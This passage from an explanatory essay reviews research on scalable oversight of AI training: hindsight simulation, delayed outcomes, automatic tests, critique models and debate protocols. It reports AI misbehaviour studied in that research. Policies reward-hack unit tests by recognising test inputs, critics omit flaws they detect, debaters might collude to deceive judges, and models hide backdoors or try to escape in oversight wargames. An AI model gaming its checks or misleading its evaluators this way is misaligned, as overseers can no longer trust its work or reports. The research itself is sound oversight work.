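Every simulation has to stop somewhere, and some consequences come later. *RLHS* gives a bound on the error this causes. Suppose each step of an outcome brings a reward between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full value, where $\gamma$ is below 1. If the simulation stops after $N$ steps, it leaves out everything from step $N + 1$ on. Two policies can differ by at most $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$ at each of those steps, so the estimated difference between them is wrong by at most

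$$\sum_{t=N+1}^{\infty} \gamma^t (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) = \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward range of 2, the bound is about 2.19 for 20 steps and 0.09 for 50. If the full returns of two outcomes differ by 1, an evaluator who saw everything would choose the better one 73 percent of the time. An evaluator who sees 20 steps might choose it anywhere between 23 and 96 percent of the time, and so could choose the worse outcome most of the time. After 50 steps, the range narrows to between 71 and 75 percent.

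The required simulation length depends heavily on how much the future matters. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, getting the bound below 0.1 takes 756 steps. The bound also assumes that every simulated step is correct. Simulation errors add to the bound and may grow as the simulation gets longer, so looking further ahead is not always better.

Williams and colleagues built an environment for risky choices in which users gave feedback after one outcome, but too early to see the outcome that mattered.

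### Waiting for real outcomes

An early version of *RLHS*, from a 2024 workshop, argued that simply delaying human feedback would reduce misalignment. Feedback based on real outcomes avoids the simulator's errors and can reflect consequences nobody thought to simulate. It can also turn systematic errors into random ones, which more data can fix. A traveler who rates a tight connection in advance may overrate it every time. After the trip, the rating depends partly on whether the first flight was late, and over many trips that luck averages out.

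The usual way of collecting labels can spoil this advantage, because a comparison records which outcome was better but not by how much. Suppose a tight connection is worth 1 if it works and −4 if the traveler misses the second flight, which happens 30 percent of the time. A longer connection is always worth 0. The tight one is worse on average, at −0.5. But travelers who compare the two afterward prefer the tight connection 73 percent of the time if it worked and 2 percent of the time if it did not:

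$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.018 = 0.517$$

The labels slightly favor the worse plan, even though every traveler knows exactly what happened. Numerical ratings would reduce the problem, though a scale from 1 to 5 gives travelers few ways to distinguish an annoying delay from a ruined holiday. Simulation has an advantage because it can repeat the same journey many times. An evaluator who saw the whole range of outcomes for each plan could judge the tight connection by its average of −0.5 and would prefer it only 38 percent of the time.

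Detecting rare harms also requires a lot of data. If one policy's advice causes serious harm in one of every 1,000 conversations and another's in two, a developer would have to follow up about 12,000 conversations with each policy before the expected difference reached two standard errors. Many of those follow-ups would fail. Someone whom a chatbot has badly misled may stop using it and never give the second rating, so the remaining ratings would make the outcomes look better than they were.

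Delay also complicates training, because evaluators have to keep labeling new behavior as the policy changes. If each round of labels takes two weeks to arrive, ten rounds take 20 weeks. A developer who doesn't wait has to train the current policy on the outcomes of an earlier policy's advice. Real outcomes may therefore be more useful for checking a simulator or choosing between finished models than for supplying every label.

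Later ratings can still be wrong if the advice has changed the person who gives them. If a chatbot encouraged someone's gambling for a year, that person might be even more pleased with it at the end. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to give long-term user satisfaction more weight. This could catch advice that people come to regret, but it would miss harm they never recognize.

### Outcomes that a program can check

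For some work, the outcome is available almost immediately. An automatic checker can run a program on test inputs or compare a math answer with a known solution. Neither check requires predicting the outcome, and persuasive writing cannot influence the result. This may be why automatic checks resisted reward hacking best in the ByteDance team's experiments.

A check can catch errors only in the cases it covers. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, basing the reward on all the unit tests improved correctness, while basing it on only the two easiest barely did. The number of tests matters because a program that fails on 5 percent of inputs would pass two randomly chosen tests 90 percent of the time, but would pass 34, the average number in that study, only 17 percent of the time.

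Training makes a weak set of tests even weaker. The calculation assumes that a program's mistakes are unrelated to the tests, but a policy trained on the same tests learns to avoid mistakes on those inputs and isn't penalized for others. In the extreme, it can write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Collecting more training problems with the same kind of tests would give it more practice at this. Adding hidden tests, or tests of a different kind, would reduce the reward for doing it.

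The damage may also spread beyond the task with the flawed check, as it did in the reward-hacking study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic. A developer who replaces human judgment with an automatic check therefore needs to prevent the model from exploiting the check.

Even a check that no model can cheat can miss problems it doesn't measure. A program can pass every test and still contain a security hole that an attacker finds a year later. The test result is a kind of foresight feedback, since it substitutes for seeing what happens when people use the program. Simulated attacks could reveal some of these holes before release, but only if they include the right kind of attack.

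### Outcomes that settle little

In the marketplace, everyone could agree on whether a television had 8K, but much advice leads to outcomes that people judge differently. If a user leaves a job on a chatbot's advice and is poorer but happier a year later, evaluators who know all the facts may still disagree about whether the advice was good. Hindsight doesn't resolve such disagreements about what matters. Differences between users cause a similar problem, and *RLHS* suggests fitting the simulated outcomes to each user's goals and tolerance for risk.

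Hindsight also doesn't show what would have happened if the person had decided differently. People in the shopping study who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not learn that the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase. An assistant could exploit this by discouraging any decision whose outcome might disappoint. The model that Williams and colleagues trained with a filter did something similar when it talked users out of booking trips.

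The simulation may leave out some harms. The marketplace simulator could report that a television lacked 8K, but the measured outcome would be the same if the assistant had also coaxed the customer into revealing private information, or if the television's cheap wiring later caused a fire in a neighbor's apartment. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple query to a world model may not capture long chains of cause and effect. Developers can add such harms to the simulation once they think of them or a real outcome reveals them.

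## Helping evaluators find out what they cannot see

Hindsight helps when the decisive fact lies in the future, but often the fact already exists somewhere in a long program or transcript and the evaluator doesn't find it. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising models on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. If evaluators go wrong mainly because they lack information, what each label is based on matters more than how many labels such a method produces. Liu and colleagues' results fit this view, since their reward model improved most when the people checking labels could search the web and have code run.

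A search engine only helps an evaluator who knows what to look up. A model that has read all the material could point the evaluator to the right place or the wrong one. A useful method therefore has to give the evaluator new information and make it hard for the model to mislead them.

### Critiques that evaluators can check

In critique, a second model (or another copy of the policy) looks for flaws before the evaluator decides.

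1. The policy answers a question.
2. The critic reads the question and the answer and comments on particular passages.
3. The evaluator checks each comment against its passage and then labels the answer.

The critic's comments show the evaluator where to look and why. The evaluator doesn't have to trust them, because confirming a reported bug is usually easier than finding one. A false comment wastes time, but it can make the label wrong only if the evaluator believes it.

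Critiques have to help a lot to reverse a majority that prefers the worse answer. In the earlier example of the well-written answer with a flaw, 20 percent of evaluators noticed the flaw, and the answer won 58 percent of comparisons. If critiques raised the share who noticed to 30 percent, the answer would still win 52 percent. If they raised it to 50 percent, the answer would win 40 percent.

In OpenAI's first large test of this kind of help, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to criticize summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. Evaluators who saw the models' critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than those who worked alone. When people had written summaries to mislead, assisted evaluators found the intended flaw 50 percent more often.

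Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their critiques improved enough to keep up. The models could often detect that an answer was flawed but not identify the flaw. The researchers found no clear sign that this gap closed as models grew, so a model's critique may omit a flaw that the model can detect.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic for computer code. Using RLHF brings back the original problem, because a contractor who can't find the bug can't tell a good critique from a bad one. To avoid this, they had contractors plant the bugs. A contractor added a subtle bug to an answer from ChatGPT, described it, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then rated several critiques of the edited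 code. These ratings were informed labels because the contractor already knew about at least one serious bug.

On code with planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time. The people who wrote the human critiques had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than they did. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, the preference for CriticGPT fell to 63 percent. A person had already caught each of those errors, so the result is weak evidence about errors that everyone misses.

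In a test that came closer to that question, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, people agreed that the critic had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6 percent of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24 percent covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Still, it shows that ordinary labels had missed many serious faults that people could recognize when shown them.

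### When a critic creates a shared mistake

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, though still more invented ones than people working without it. McAleese and colleagues could not say which balance between catching real bugs and avoiding invented ones would be best for RLHF, because they didn't train a policy on the resulting labels. They warn that critics could remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones.

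Such a bias would undo some of the benefit of pooling many evaluators' labels. If the evaluators all believe the same false comment from a critic, they make the same mistake, and pooling their labels no longer cancels it out.

A recent workplace trial shows how hard it can be to tell whether reviewers are judging better or being swayed by the same source. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked AI-generated video advertisements for mistakes such as a wrongly drawn product. On the same 60 advertisements, a majority marked the product wrong in 58 percent of scenes when they could see the findings of AI judges. When the findings were hidden, reviewers marked it wrong in 26 percent of scenes on average. One reviewer who had marked far fewer scenes than a colleague came close to the others once the findings were visible.

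The study attributes part of the difference to one reviewer's fading attention, which the findings would correct. But reviewers would also agree more if they all deferred to the same tool. They did spend longer on each advertisement with the findings on screen (a median of 4.1 minutes, against 2.9 without them), which suggests that they weren't simply accepting the findings. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since one is a majority verdict and the other is an average.

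### Two models with opposite interests

When no other model challenges a critic, the evaluator has to catch its mistakes alone. Debate, which Irving and others proposed in 2018, has a second model look for those mistakes. The two models defend different answers, and each earns its reward by persuading the evaluator, who acts as judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the judge was not allowed to read.

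1. Two copies of a model read the story. One has to defend the correct answer and the other a wrong one.
2. In each of three rounds, both write up to 150 words at the same time, having seen the earlier rounds. They can quote the story, and a program marks whether each quotation matches the text exactly.
3. The judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

The verified quotations give the evaluator new information. A debater can still quote selectively, but its opponent has read the same story and benefits from quoting what the first debater left out.

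Whether this is enough to discourage lying depends on how often the opponent can expose a lie. Suppose a lie raises a debater's chance of winning by $g$ if it goes unexposed and lowers it by $\ell$ if the opponent exposes it, which happens with probability $e$. Lying pays only if

$$(1 - e)\,g > e\,\ell$$

If $g$ is 20 percentage points and $\ell$ is 30, lying becomes a losing strategy once the opponent exposes more than 40 percent of lies. To expose a lie, the opponent has to convince the judge, so it must both know that the claim is false and be able to demonstrate it.

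Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge guessing at random would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

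The human result is close to the 89 percent that people scored with the full text in an earlier study. However, Khan and colleagues selected clearer questions, on which people with the full text should score higher than 89 percent. The strongest language-model judge scored about 93 percent with the text.

They also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a simulated judge found most convincing. Judges became less accurate with more persuasive consultants but more accurate with more persuasive debaters. In earlier experiments, selecting for approval had led single models to mislead evaluators, but here it helped when an equally capable opponent could reply. The result comes from choosing among samples rather than from training, and RLHF may already have made these models poor at lying.

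Most of the judges' mistakes in debates happened because the honest debater had picked weak quotations. Letting the judge ask the debaters questions made no difference. But on the 65 percent of questions where judges were at least 75 percent sure, they were right 94 percent of the time. A developer could train on the labels from those questions and send the rest to an auditor.

Newer evidence from human judges is more modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured what judges believed before each debate, because a judge who already knows the answer makes any method look good. People's accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent, an improvement that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.028), but over two-fifths of their judgments were still wrong. The study also describes a benefit on related subtopics, where accuracy went from 51 to 58 percent,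 but a p-value of 1.0 is no evidence that the benefit carried over. Weaker AI judges did not correct themselves in the same way, so simulated judges may be a poor guide to how people respond to debate.

### Hidden text and missing skill

The judges in Khan and colleagues' study could understand the text but did not have it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate both when judges lacked information and when they lacked skill, using nine sets of questions. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were four language models of different strengths.

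| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden from judge | Debate compared with answering alone, same information as debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No gain | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Debate helped most judges when it showed them text they hadn't seen, but it helped little or not at all when they already had the same information as the debaters. Even on tasks where only the debaters could read the article, all the judges did best when they were given the article instead. Showing evaluators the evidence is therefore better than debate whenever a developer can do so and the evaluators have time to read it.

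These experiments support the view that judges lack information, at least on tasks built around a hidden text. They offer less evidence that debate helps judges who lack skill. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges were at a disadvantage because they had been trained to answer questions rather than judge debates. The study used no human judges and trained no debaters. Additional rounds of debate did not improve accuracy.

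They also let models choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a developer would use these methods. On the questions without a hidden article, the model chose correctly 84 percent of the time. A judge who always agreed with it would be 84 percent accurate but would never correct it, so training on that judge's labels would reinforce every mistake. Consultancy came close to this, because judges were about equally convinced by the consultant's correct and incorrect choices. In debate, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, though they also rejected more correct ones.

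People face the same temptation. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people supervising an AI system that they knew was usually but not always right, and concludes that it is hard to give them useful help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy, a setup in which a judge hears from a single consultant. It adds that in earlier experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

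*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is closer to RLHF because it uses debate to produce the training signal. The judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument about that answer, then decides what reward the answer deserves. According to the study, this helps weak judges reward stronger models.

### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

For long pieces of work, theorists have proposed recursive debate, which narrows a dispute until a person can settle it. Suppose one model writes a large change to a program and a second model flags a function as returning the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one step, which calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. An evaluator can check the version number without understanding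 the rest of the program.

Debate assumes that a debater who knows an argument is wrong can find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that, in debates between people, the dishonest side could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the argument was wrong. They called these obfuscated arguments and had no remedy for them.

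The standard example concerns prime numbers. A fast test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors, and finding those factors can be practically impossible. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the numbers that could be factors into ranges, and says that each range contains no factor. Both debaters can run the fast test and know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which.

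Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, and neither debater knows where the error is. If the honest debater has to challenge a single step, it will pick a sound one 99.9 percent of the time, and the dishonest debater will appear to the judge to be right. The judge could instead reject any argument that the opponent says contains an error they can't locate, but then a dishonest opponent could defeat any long argument, even a correct one.

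One solution is to make the AI system write out its whole argument in steps that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the full argument can be far too long even for an AI system to produce, although the system's own reasoning was short.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose changing the opponent's task. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The opponent, called the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then chooses one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and a human judges the last one. The prover gains only if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error.

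Suppose the prover offers ten claims that must all be true, and both models know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can reject the overall conclusion while giving each claim a 90 percent chance. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90 percent is too low, and the truth of that claim then decides the reward, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 otherwise:

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

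The prover can no longer benefit from an error that neither side can locate. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than its opponent.

The drawback is that some correct arguments also lose. To be sure of winning, an honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small errors in its parts. If each part has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most $\rho\epsilon$, so a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most of them do has $\rho = 4$. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has $\rho = 10$, because a 1 percent chance of error in each step could make the conclusion wrong 10 percent of the time.

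Stability also affects how clear the training signal is. In a debate of depth $d$, the honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$. At depth 3, that is 1/256 for $\rho = 4$ and 1/10,000 for $\rho = 10$. The theorem's bound on the estimator's computation grows with the square of the precision required, so keeping a dishonest prover's reward below 1/10,000 rather than 1/256 could take about 1,500 times as much computation.

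The proof also assumes that the honest prover can answer every smaller question in its argument. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original main theorem that came from its definition of stability. Nobody has yet shown that models trained with the protocol behave as the proof predicts.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that ordinary debate is too demanding for weak judges. It instead has the models work together to reduce their disagreement to simple points that a judge can verify. But cooperation may weaken a model's motive to expose the other's lies, so this approach needs to give the models some other reason to be honest.

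### Stronger models and more persuasive ones

The gap in ability between a model and its evaluator will probably widen. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how this affects oversight by having weaker language models supervise stronger ones in four games. They measured general ability by Chatbot Arena Elo ratings, where a gap of 400 points means users would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91 percent of the time.

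| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect hidden malicious behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

The estimates account for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 72 percent of the time both succeed only 52 percent of the time. The success rate falls further as the gap in capability grows.

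Debate ranked first, but this means little because a judge guessing at random would score 50 percent. A more hopeful result is that more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. This helps developers who can use a strong, trusted model as the judge, but it doesn't help human judges in the same way, since people don't improve with each new generation of models.

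The percentages are rough because Engels and colleagues extrapolated them from fitted lines. The models also acted deceptively only because prompts told them to. In the coding game, more capable models succeeded more often because they wrote backdoors that worked, not because they hid the backdoors better.

Evaluators may also be easy to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts had prepared and could win £1,000 bonuses. The advantage seems to come from producing more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length.

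These experiments measured persuasion rather than accuracy, so they do not show that judges of debates would choose wrong answers. Both sides in a debate also have the same advantage. A single critic or consultant has no opponent, and can mislead an evaluator by making more true but selective statements than the evaluator has time to check. Word limits, like those Khan and colleagues used, should reduce this risk, but they also limit how much evidence the judge sees.

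*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models persuaded people who were unsure of true and false claims equally well. False arguments did relatively worse only against people who were already confident of the truth. Evaluators who lack information are usually unsure, so they would have little protection against false arguments. Arguing for the truth also gave AI persuaders less of an advantage than it gave human ones.

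### Knowledge that helpers lack or keep to themselves

A helper can pass on only what it knows, so its access to evidence matters as much as its intelligence. In the clean log example, a critic that reads the same log as the evaluator can add only general suspicion. A critic that can inspect the machine could quote the command that discarded the errors, and a program could verify the quotation. Verified quotations would also help an evaluator who has the full record but only ten minutes to read it.

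Critique and debate bring out different facts. A critic looking for flaws has no reason to mention a hidden success, such as the NumPy installation that left a silent log. A debater defending that episode would gain by showing that NumPy runs. But if two answers rely on the same false statistic, neither debater gains by exposing it, because that would damage both answers equally. A critic rewarded for finding any real flaw would still gain by pointing out the false statistic.

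Both methods can make up for missing skill when someone can break the problem into pieces the evaluator can check. The evaluator who reads no Japanese could use a dictionary to confirm that one translation says "grandmother" where the letter says "aunt". It is harder to check this way whether the letter's tone is warm or merely polite, and the evaluator may trust whichever helper sounds more sure.

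Some facts are unknown to everyone in a debate. Debaters could improve the traveler's forecast by saying how often people miss a forty-minute connection, but neither knows whether this flight will be late. If an error left no evidence, debate can only produce better-informed guesses.

The hardest case is a fact that the helpers know and don't reveal, like the missing diamond in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In a debate, the losing side gives up reward by keeping quiet, so it has a reason to speak if it is guided by reward. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge instead. The risk seems greater when both debaters are copies of the policy whose work they are discussing.

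Developers can partly test for this by planting failures, as McAleese and colleagues did with bugs. If assisted evaluators found 90 of 100 planted failures, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. That estimate would apply only to failures like the planted ones. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs differed noticeably from natural ones, and a policy trained against assisted evaluators would tend to keep the failures that the evaluators' helpers don't report.
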